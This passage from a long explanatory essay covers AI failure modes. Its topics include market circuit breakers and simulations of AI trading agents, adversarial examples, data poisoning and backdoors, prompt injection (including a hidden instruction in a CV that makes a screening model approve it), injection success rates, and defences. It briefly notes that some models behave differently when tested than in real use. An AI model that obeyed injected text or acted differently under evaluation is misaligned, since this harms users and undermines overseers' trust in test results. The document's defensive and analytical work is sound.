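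Goldstein is confident that such results carry over to real markets, since nothing in the programs distinguishes a laboratory from a market. That is a fair point about simple Q-learning, but it doesn't show that the simulated market resembles a real one. A program that learns against three similar programs and a stylised group of followers might learn to behave differently against thousands of different traders.

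### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker can halt trading before anyone knows why prices are falling. In the United States, market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all shares when the S&P 500 index falls too far below its previous close. Price bands apply to one security at a time and block trades at prices too far from its average over the preceding five minutes.

| Rule | Limit | What happens |
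|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | 7% fall in the S&P 500 | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Market-wide, level 2 | 13% fall | 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Market-wide, level 3 | 20% fall | Trading ends for the day |
| Price band, larger companies | Generally 5% either side of the average | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the market stays at the limit for 15 seconds |
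| Price band, most other shares | Generally 10% either side of the average | The same |

Under a price band, if a large company's shares have averaged $100 over the last five minutes, nobody can sell them for less than $95. A band like this would have prevented the penny trades of 6 May 2010. The market-wide rule in force that day did not halt trading, because its first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow and the Dow fell about 9%. Regulators approved the present thresholds in 2012, and they first triggered halts in March 2020, on four days.

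Exchanges operate these rules with the regulator's approval. A halt works only if all the exchanges stop together, because otherwise orders move to those still open. A single trading firm can protect itself by stopping its own program, but on 6 May many firms withdrew one by one, which was part of the problem. Halts harm people who need to trade while trading is stopped. Traders who see a limit approaching may also hurry to sell before it takes effect, which pushes the price closer to the limit.

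Circuit breakers suit sudden joint failures much better than collusion, because programs that collude by trading less than they should will not move the index by the 7% needed to trigger a halt. A halt also would not have directly helped the simulated fund, because its investors left by redeeming from the fund rather than by selling shares on an exchange.

### When the halts caused trouble: 24 August 2015

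On Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese shares, the Dow dropped by almost 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. The S&P 500 fell by a little over 5%, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. The price bands did take effect, and staff at the US markets regulator later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 securities that day.

Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, including SPY. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns. That morning, many of those shares had not started trading or were paused, so trading firms could not be sure what the fund was worth. They also risked buying it and then being unable to sell its holdings. Some firms therefore bid very low or stayed away, and certain funds briefly lost a quarter or more of their price while the shares they owned fell far less.

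A fund's fall could then trigger a pause under its own price band. The pause removed another price that traders used as a guide, and trading sometimes restarted with so few buyers that the security soon paused again. Each pause followed the rule, but the rule treated each security separately although their prices depended on one another. The safeguard therefore produced an emergent failure, much as route flap damping did on the internet. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure so that trading in a paused security resumes only after its main exchange has reopened it, which gives buyers and sellers one place to find a price.

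The episode shows that a pause in one security is useful only if traders can still work out what that security is worth. The market would not necessarily have been safer without bands, since some trades might then have happened at even stranger prices.

### Stopping the programs themselves

A circuit breaker stops everyone's trading in response to price moves. In a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need safeguards similar to "circuit breakers or kill switches" that could restrict or suspend everyone's trading if defective AI models made prices collapse (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule.

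A switch that stopped only AI programs could act before prices had fallen far, and would leave other traders free to buy. But its operator would have to know which orders came from which programs. Stopping a program also stops its buying, not just its selling, and may leave its owner with a position that nobody is managing. A regulator or an exchange could require firms to connect their programs to such a switch. A firm that built its own could not stop its rivals' programs, and would bear the whole cost of stopping while they kept trading.

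Danielsson (2024) proposes that authorities respond with automation of their own, including automated crisis facilities and direct links between their AI systems and those of private firms. Such facilities would presumably let a central bank supply money as fast as programs withdraw it. The argument rests on a theoretical model in which AI makes crises faster and more severe, so a response that waits for a committee would come too late. The danger is that an automatic rescue would itself interact with traders' programs, which could learn to exploit it.

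### Rehearsing a crisis with many programs

Stopping a failure in progress is expensive, so it helps to find dangerous combinations beforehand. Breeden said in June that the Bank was working with the Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, on experimental simulations of groups of AI agents. In this work, called Project Logos, researchers observe language-model agents in a simulated market to find which design features could drive herding, where many traders buy or sell together. They can also test remedies, such as giving the agents objectives that include the public interest.

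The Bank had already described some of this work in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In it, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation by Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in financial services. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), Breeden wrote that testing would focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off.

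In her June speech, Breeden went further and questioned the rules. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", she said, and she thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read this as a possible shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough. Breeden left the updated assessment of AI's risks to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) followed a week later, on 7 July.

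A central bank is well placed to run a joint simulation because it can ask competing firms to take part. One firm can simulate its own program but has to guess at everyone else's. The firms would have to share their programs or realistic substitutes, but many guard their trading methods closely. Even then the results might mislead. Breeden mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, a serious problem for any simulation meant to predict their trading. A simulation can still reveal a failure nobody had thought of, but one that finds no failure is weaker evidence that the real market is safe.

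### A register of programs

Anyone running such a simulation must first know which programs to include. Chiodo and Müller propose creating a register in phases, along with licences for deployment and closer monitoring. If a register had listed the pricing rules of the two booksellers' programs, anyone could have multiplied the two numbers in those rules and seen that prices would grow.

A learning program's behaviour is much harder to predict from its code. Two copies of the same Q-learning program can develop different strategies after different experiences, and a strategy can change after the program is registered. Anand and colleagues therefore want supervisors to collect information about the type of AI that firms use and how they trained it. With that information, a supervisor could have told apart the two kinds of investor in their experiment, but could not have predicted what each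 language-model investor would choose.

Only a public authority can make every firm register its programs. A firm that publishes a list of its own programs gains little if its competitors keep theirs secret, and it may give away valuable information. The authority has to keep the entries up to date and protect them, and small traders have to bear the cost of filing entries.

Some of the programs may belong to people financial regulators don't normally supervise. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that trades on prediction markets without supervision. The commentary quotes an April assessment by the Bank's Financial Policy Committee that the financial system had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed systemic risk, though the risks could grow rapidly. The hydrologist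 objects that the committee was looking at institutions, while thousands of individuals were building similar systems on the same few models. A register of banks' programs would miss these individuals, though one person's account doesn't establish how many there are.

### Whether different models make a market safer

If many programs rely on the same model, using more varied models seems an obvious remedy because it could make their trades less correlated. Suppose 100 programs each buy or sell one contract, with equal probability. If their choices are independent, the standard deviation of the net imbalance between buying and selling is √100, or 10 contracts. If each pair of programs has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation is √(100 + 9,900*ρ*). It rises to about 33 contracts when *ρ* is 0.1 and to 100 when *ρ* is 1. Lower correlation therefore tends to produce a smaller imbalance,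 which other traders can absorb more easily.

Recent evidence suggests the correlation may rise as models improve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaces ordinary trading programs in a simulated market with language-model agents. The more capable models were more alike in their non-corrective behaviour, roughly meaning actions that do not bring the price back towards the asset's true value. Yet adding more of these agents brought prices closer to the true value overall. A rule that made some firms use weaker models could reduce the risk of all firms being wrong together, but it could also make prices less accurate in normal times.

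One firm can't make a market diverse on its own, because diversity also depends on what its competitors choose. A firm that switches to an unusual model bears the whole loss if that model performs worse, while the benefit is spread across the market. A supervisor could measure how much trading depends on each model and set limits, or set stricter requirements for firms that use the most common one. But counting models is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. The language-model investors in the simulated fund all used the same model and still made different choices, and programs from different companies may react to the same news in the same way.

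Diversity can also make outcomes harder to predict. In an interview about the simulated fund, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes this as a trade-off between the stability of language models and the coordination of Q-learning. When investors hold different expectations, a fund does not know whether to prepare for five redemptions or 25. At *θ* = 0.6, an investor who stays receives about 1.17 with five redemptions and 0.90 with 25. The fund can keep enough cash for the worst case, but cash earns less than its investments.

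The objection is stronger than it first appears. In the game without defaults, the uniform Q-learning programs all stayed invested when *θ* was between 0.558 and about 0.76, which was the best outcome for everyone, while some of the varied language-model investors redeemed. Diversity made the outcome worse in that range. It helped only where the uniform programs would all have made the wrong choice, because it limited the damage. The case for diversity is therefore strongest where a shared mistake would be ruinous, and weaker where programs need to agree.

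Differences in information may offer some of the same protection without making the programs' reasoning unpredictable. In another version of the experiment, each language-model investor received a slightly different private estimate of *θ* instead of the true value. Their reasoning then converged on the same kind of rule, which was to redeem if the estimate fell below a cutoff. In one run at *θ* = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed because their estimates fell on different sides of the cutoff. But the estimates differed from the true value by at most 0.05, so if *θ* had fallen far enough, every estimate would have been below the cutoff and every investor would have redeemed at once.

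## Adversarial inputs and the defences against them

Someone who sends a system an adversarial input is trying to make it fail, unlike the investors in the simulated fund, and often doesn't need to break into anything first. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) points out that a person can submit a doctored image to an image-recognition service as any customer would, without special privileges. Passwords and access controls are therefore little help against such attacks.

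### What makes an input adversarial

One of their examples is an X-ray to which an attacker adds noise, changing a model's answer from normal to abnormal. Other things could cause the same mistake. A worn detector might add noise of its own, a hospital might buy a scanner whose images look different from the training data, or a healthy patient might have an oddly shaped rib that the model never learned to interpret. The attacker's noise is an adversarial input. Failures caused by the worn detector, the new scanner or the odd rib count as bad design, like the misreading of a snow-covered sign, because nobody chose those inputs to mislead the model. (Researchers call cases like the odd rib "natural adversarial examples", which is confusing because they involve no adversary.)

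An input can be adversarial even if nobody has altered it. Suppose a fraudster searches an archive for a genuine X-ray that the model misreads and attaches it to an insurance claim. The X-ray is adversarial because the fraudster chose it to make the model err. The false orders used in spoofing are adversarial for a similar reason. But this definition depends on the chooser's aim, which the image doesn't show, so an investigator who has only the X-ray may be unable to tell an attack from an accidental error.

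Attackers can also interfere earlier, by tampering with the examples a model learns from. In its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this poisoning and distinguishes it from evasion, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a finished model. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a test in which researchers added malicious examples, at a rate of 8%, to the training data of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The predicted dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

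A poisoned model can fail on patients whom no attacker selected. Screening the inputs to the finished model would not protect these patients, so the model's owner has to find the bad training examples and retrain the model. A backdoor attack combines poisoning with evasion. The attacker uses poisoned data to make the model respond to a particular pattern, such as a small coloured square, and later submits an input that contains it.

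### Small changes that add up

According to NIST, researchers showed in 2004 that carefully chosen changes could get messages past simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to mislead neural networks, the layered models that recognise images. The altered pictures often looked identical to the originals. Early explanations blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear models.

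A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results into a score, and chooses a class according to whether the score is positive or negative:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most *e*. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by *e* and raises every input that has a negative weight by *e*. Each change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

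*e* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Suppose a greyscale image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the model gives each pixel a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, can lower the score by only 0.0001 per pixel, but by 1 in total. An image that the model correctly recognised as a stop sign with a score of 0.64 would then score −0.36, and the model would no longer recognise it.

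Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes lighter or darker, the standard deviation of the shift is 0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.01²), or 0.01, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieves. With weights of equal size, the attacker's advantage over random changes is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 1,000 for an image of a million pixels.

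Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits. After they shifted each pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the weights, it misclassified 99%. The change is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

A neural network's gradient measures how quickly its error would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to make every pixel brighter or darker by the same small amount, whichever would increase the error. This "fast gradient sign method" takes one step and very little computing. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Another network's answer changed when the pixels of a photograph were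 altered by only the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the explanation more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so within a small region of possible images the score is exactly a weighted sum, and the weights change at the region's border. If the linear explanation were literally true, a photograph and its altered version would lie in the same region. They lay in different regions, and a step in the attacker's direction crossed more borders than a step in a random direction.

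This result counts against the strict form of the explanation, at least for the networks in the test. It doesn't affect the model for 3s and 7s, where the arithmetic is exact. It also doesn't show how much the weights change at each border. If they change only a little, many small shifts could still add up across several regions, which may be why such a crude attack works on networks.

### Real patterns that people cannot see

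In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that do help to predict what the picture shows. A model trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones with a small change to the photograph.

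They define this precisely for a choice between two classes. Let the correct label *y* be +1 or −1, and let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly a pattern appears in image *x*. The pattern is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, which means it tends to indicate the correct class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every image. Suppose the outline of an animal scores 0.8 on average and the attacker can reduce that by 0.1. The average is still 0.7, so the outline is robust. A fine texture that scores 0.3 is also useful, but if the attacker can reduce that by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the texture tends to indicate the wrong class.

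The main evidence is an experiment with labels that look wrong to people. Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each image slightly so that an ordinary model put it in a different class. The model might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat, while a person would still see a dog. They then labelled the picture "cat" and trained a new model on thousands of such pictures. They tested the new model on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

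| Training images | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, each with a randomly chosen new label | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The lowest figure is the most informative, because in that version every dog in the training set had the same wrong label. A model that had learned from the visible shapes would have called real dogs cats and scored worse than guessing. The new model must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. With random labels, a little visible information about the new label can leak into the images, which might explain a small part of the 63.3%.

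The same account explains why an adversarial example made for one model often works on another, which is called transfer. Two models trained on similar photographs probably learn similar faint patterns. Transfer allows an attacker who can't inspect a company's model to prepare the attack on their own model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a reply whose title rejects the account's conclusion, still says that the account explains both the existence of adversarial examples and their transfer well.

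*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether the patterns are real features of the world or artefacts, which is harder to settle. If most of the cats in a collection had been photographed with one make of camera, for example, a trace left by that camera would predict "cat" within the collection but not elsewhere. The relabelling experiment could not detect such a problem, because its test photographs came from the same collection. People can sometimes perceive the patterns too. When asked to guess the machine's answer for some kinds of adversarial image, they were right at rates well above chance.

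### Whether the weakness is a design fault

On the linear account, networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because engineers choose models that behave almost linearly, which are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues see a tension between ease of training and resistance to attack. A more strongly non-linear model might avoid the weakness, if someone found a good way to train it.

By Ilyas and colleagues' account, the fault lies in the specification. The training objective rewarded correct answers, and the model learned patterns that produce them, but the objective did not require patterns that a person would recognise. Like the car that stopped for a plastic bag, the model did what its makers had specified. Another type of network trained on the same objective would probably learn the same patterns.

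Both accounts can be partly right. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist, and cite another researcher's adversarial examples that exploit no useful patterns. The practical advice is also similar, since Goodfellow and colleagues observe that standard training does not require models to resist attack and that developers have to add this requirement. On either account, the makers could in principle reduce the model's vulnerability, but the failure still counts as adversarial. How much blame they deserve for leaving the vulnerability in place is a separate question.

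### Why average accuracy says little about the worst case

Developers usually report the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. If *L*(*x*) is the model's error on image *x*, they are measuring

average over *x* of *L*(*x*)

An attacker cares about a different quantity, the error after the most damaging permitted change *d*:

average over *x* of the largest *L*(*x* + *d*)

Nothing forces these two numbers to be close. For the 3s and 7s, they were 1.6% and at least 99%.

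More random testing does not expose this weakness. In the stop sign example, the score has to fall by 0.64 before the answer changes, which is 64 standard deviations of the random shift. The chance of that is below 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰, by a standard inequality for sums of random signs. A tester who tried only random changes would almost certainly never see the model fail and could conclude that it was stable, even though an attacker who knew the weights could alter the answer in one attempt.

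An attack's average success rate can also mislead, because an attacker needs only one combination of conditions in which it works. The road-sign stickers that Wang and colleagues tested had a low average success rate, but they worked every time in two combinations of sign, attack and vehicle.

### Instructions and data in one channel

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score job applications. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

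Security engineers faced a similar problem with SQL, a language for giving instructions to databases. Many early websites built SQL instructions by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor could type more SQL and the database would execute it. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the instruction and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database stores or compares the text but never executes it.

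That remedy depends on the database handling instructions and data differently, which a language model does not do. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the CV as one sequence of tokens, or pieces of words. It uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers can put markers around the CV, or train the model to give their instructions priority over anything in a document. David C considers such methods worthwhile, but they only make the model less likely to follow the wrong text, and no rule in the software prevents it from doing so.

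A stricter separation between instructions and data would also prevent agents from doing some things that users want. If someone asks an agent to install a program by following its manual, the agent should carry out the instructions in the manual. Whether a sentence is an instruction or data depends on what the user intended, which may not be clear from the sentence itself.

A person who saw the hidden sentence in the CV would understand it in the same way as the model, so neither the linear account nor the faint patterns are needed to explain this weakness. The model's mistake is about who has the authority to give orders, which is why David C compares it to a "confused deputy", security engineers' name for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting for them. Engineers can usually repair such a program, but he argues that a language model is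 "inherently confusable" and that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text for the model to find rather than typing it in directly. According to NIST, this can interrupt a service, make its results wrong, or expose private information. It is less clear how often criminals use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a survey by Ox Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks. Of the "skills", or add-on packages for agents, that Ox flagged as suspicious between July and October 2026, 26% contained prompt injection or a related attack. Because the figure covers only suspicious skills, it does not show how common attacks are among skills in general.

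### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The attacker, who controls the text of one marketing e-mail in the inbox, tries to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

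In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

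Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker usually has to guess. But each attack had only a single turn to work, so participants could not adapt to the agent's behaviour. The models tested also predate GPT-5.6 Sol, so current ones may do better or worse.

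A low success rate per attempt gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can easily send more e-mails. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. With an 8.5% chance, it would reach 83% after 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since if one message fails, a close copy will probably fail too. But during the competition the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

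Such rates are hard to compare between studies, and an agent that scores 2% on one test may not be safer than one that scores 10% on another. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) reviews the existing tests and finds that they differ in where the hostile text enters and in what counts as success. One test counts leaked private data, another counts choices of the wrong tool, and a third gives separate scores for partial progress and for reaching the attacker's goal.

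### Training on attacks

The most direct defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. Developers generate attacks against the model while it is learning, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and repeat this as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to ordinary and altered digits:

training error = ½ *L*(*x*) + ½ *L*(*x* + *d*)

where *d* is the change that the fast gradient sign method produces for the model in its current state. The share of altered digits that the network got wrong fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When it was wrong, however, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

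They also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacks, depending on the type of noise. In the linear model, random changes nearly cancel out, so training on them rarely includes the combination that would mislead the network.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. NIST calls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness inherent. The account by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that this happens because a model prevented from using faint patterns has less information to work with. In one comparison by Goodfellow and colleagues, however, adversarial training slightly reduced the error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

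A more serious limitation is that the model learns to resist the attacks used in its training but may not resist others. NIST says researchers have a history of testing defences against weak attacks, and that stronger attacks later broke those defences. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it. Dziemian and colleagues note that in 2025 tests, adaptive attackers could easily bypass defences that had reportedly stopped every attack.

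Developers train language-model agents in a similar way, with automated tools that write thousands of injections. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study in which the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with attacks that were in neither collection. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other copy.

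The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, which made the collection larger but no more varied. The difference of eight tasks is small and could be partly luck, and the original model was already known to be weak on the 40 tasks used. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons.

The PIPETTE system rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their messages over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. This gap is another reason to distrust an average over standard attacks.

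Filters that look for suspicious text can discard information that the agent needs. One such filter, PromptGuard, throws away the whole document when it flags one. Under one attack it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent completed only about 16% of its users' tasks, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working.

### A guarantee within a fixed distance

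A certified defence replaces the contest between attackers and defenders with a proof of robustness. The best known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave a rigorous mathematical basis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise on each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.

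Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common answer, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the system's answer. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

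If *σ* is 0.5, *p*A is 0.9 and *p*B is 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. On the usual 255-step brightness scale, an attacker within that limit could change a single pixel by about 163 steps or 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each.

The linear model of the stop sign shows where the formula comes from. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each of the 10,000 pixels gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(10,000 × 0.01²), which is also 0.5. The original score of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so about 90% of the noisy copies still count as stop signs. To change the answer, the attacker has to lower the score by 0.64, which with these weights takes a change of size 0.64, the value of *R*. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all models that give the same answer on 90% of noisy copies, a linear one is the easiest to mislead, so misleading any of the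 others takes a change of at least *R*.

The attack that changed every pixel by 0.01 has size √(10,000 × 0.01²), or 1, so the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee would cover a change of 0.006 per pixel, which has size 0.6 and leaves the score positive, at 0.04.

The guarantee is expensive in accuracy, because the model has to recognise images through heavy noise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results:

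| Size of change | Correct, and provably unaffected by any change of that size | Correct on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The system also has to estimate the two probabilities by classifying many noisy copies of each image, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty. Exact proofs avoid this estimate, but in 2019 they worked only for networks of moderate size.

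Like any proof about a program, the certificate guarantees only what its specification states. It guarantees that the answer will not change, but the original answer may be wrong. It also covers only changes that are small by this one measure. A sticker on a road sign may completely alter a few hundred pixels, which is a large change by that measure even if a driver barely notices it. The measure has no obvious meaning for prompt injection, since one added sentence can turn a harmless e-mail into an attack, and nobody has a formula for the distance between the two.

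### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Since nobody can guarantee that a language model will ignore hostile text, David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. He recommends that while a model is processing text from an outside party, it should have no more privileges than that party would have. This rule came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

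Suppose an assistant can read its user's e-mail, search private files and send messages. A stranger who e-mails the user has no right to search the files or send messages in the user's name, so when the assistant opens the stranger's e-mail, ordinary code outside the model switches off both abilities. If the e-mail contains an injection, the model may still try to send a private file, but the attempt fails. The code works however the attack is worded, because it does not need to recognise the attack. A working limit on Knight's router would have had the same advantage. A failed attempt is also a useful warning, since attackers usually need several tries to perfect an injection.

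The restriction also has to apply to anything the assistant derives from the text. If the assistant summarises the stranger's e-mail and later reads that summary with all its privileges restored, the summary may still contain the injection. Developers therefore have to track both the outside material and anything the model has derived from it.

Even a perfect restriction leaves some harm possible. In the competition's urgent e-mail scenario, the assistant caused harm by marking a message as read and leaving it out of a summary. The attacker did not need private files or outgoing messages, and the assistant could hardly do its job without being able to write summaries. Restrictions limit the attacker to the powers that the task requires, but when the task is important, those powers may be enough to cause harm.

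They also make the agent less useful. For example, an assistant barred from acting on strangers' e-mails can't accept a meeting with a new customer. Developers can let it ask for the user's approval instead, but a person who has approved a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one carefully, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

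## Failures with several causes, and other ways of classifying them

An engineer who limits what a deceived assistant can do is changing a design in order to stop an attacker, so the repair belongs to two of the three categories at once. Many incidents do too. Someone who still wants to give every failure a single category could argue from three premises:

1. Every failure has one decisive cause.
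2. That cause lies in one place: inside a program, between programs or with an attacker.
3. Removing it would have prevented the harm.

If all three hold, an investigator only has to find the decisive cause, see where it lies, and check the answer by asking what would have happened without that cause. Philosophers call this last step a counterfactual test.

The test works well for a failure with one cause, but in other cases it can identify several causes or none. Suppose a program sends wrong orders and a limit that should stop them is broken. Repairing either fault would prevent the harm, so both pass the test. Now suppose a burglar can enter through either of two unlocked doors. Locking only one would not prevent the burglary, so neither unlocked door passes, even though the unlocked doors contributed to the burglary.

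### A false report from the White House

At 1:08 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, posted a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. According to Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, share prices fell for two minutes, taking the Dow from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1%. The agency quickly denied the report, and the Dow had recovered by 1:18. Gambini (2015), in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*, puts the S&P 500's brief loss in value at more than $136 billion.

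Traders disagreed about what happened in those two minutes. Some thought programs had read the tweet and sold. This was possible, since Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters already sold news coded for trading programs to use (Fortune, 2013). A consultant also told Dawn that many programs simply counted positive and negative words. Other traders thought people had read the tweet and briefly stopped buying, and that programs treated the drop in buying as a signal that prices were about to fall.

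On either account, the hackers count as a cause under the counterfactual test, because without them there would have been no tweet. The other programs probably count too, because one fund's program selling alone would hardly have moved an index of 30 large companies. The fall needed many sellers reacting to the same text or to one another.

How much bad design contributed to the fall depends on whether trading programs were reacting to the tweet or to other traders. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false report never appeared on the agency's own news wire. Checking the wire for confirmation would have prevented most of the fall if the programs sold because of the tweet, but would have made little difference if they were reacting to other traders. In either case, a program that only counts alarming words is badly designed. It might also sell on a review of a film in which the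 White House blows up, even though the review wasn't written to mislead it.

The incident therefore had at least two necessary causes and perhaps three, which contradicts the premise of a single decisive cause. The hackers acted first and on purpose, which is good reason to blame them but not to treat them as the one decisive cause, because the other causes were still necessary. A trading firm that wants to avoid a repetition also can't do much about hackers.

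The tweet may not have been an adversarial input to the trading programs. The hackers did attack the Associated Press, and MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that attempts to trick people on its corporate network into giving away information came first. But they may have wanted to embarrass the agency or frighten its readers without thinking about trading programs. Some experts thought the wording seemed designed for computers to pick up. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, but nobody had confirmed this at the time.

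Tero Karppi, who studied the incident with Kate Crawford, told Gambini that it was an example of algorithms working as designed, although many people cite it as a system failure. He also said that outsiders can hardly find out what a particular trading algorithm does, because its owner keeps it secret. These remarks are hard to reconcile because, without the owners' specifications, an outsider can say that the programs behaved as one would expect, but not that each did what its owner wanted.

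### A race between two copies of one program

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing services to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other services failed as a result, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives an unusually detailed account of the cause.

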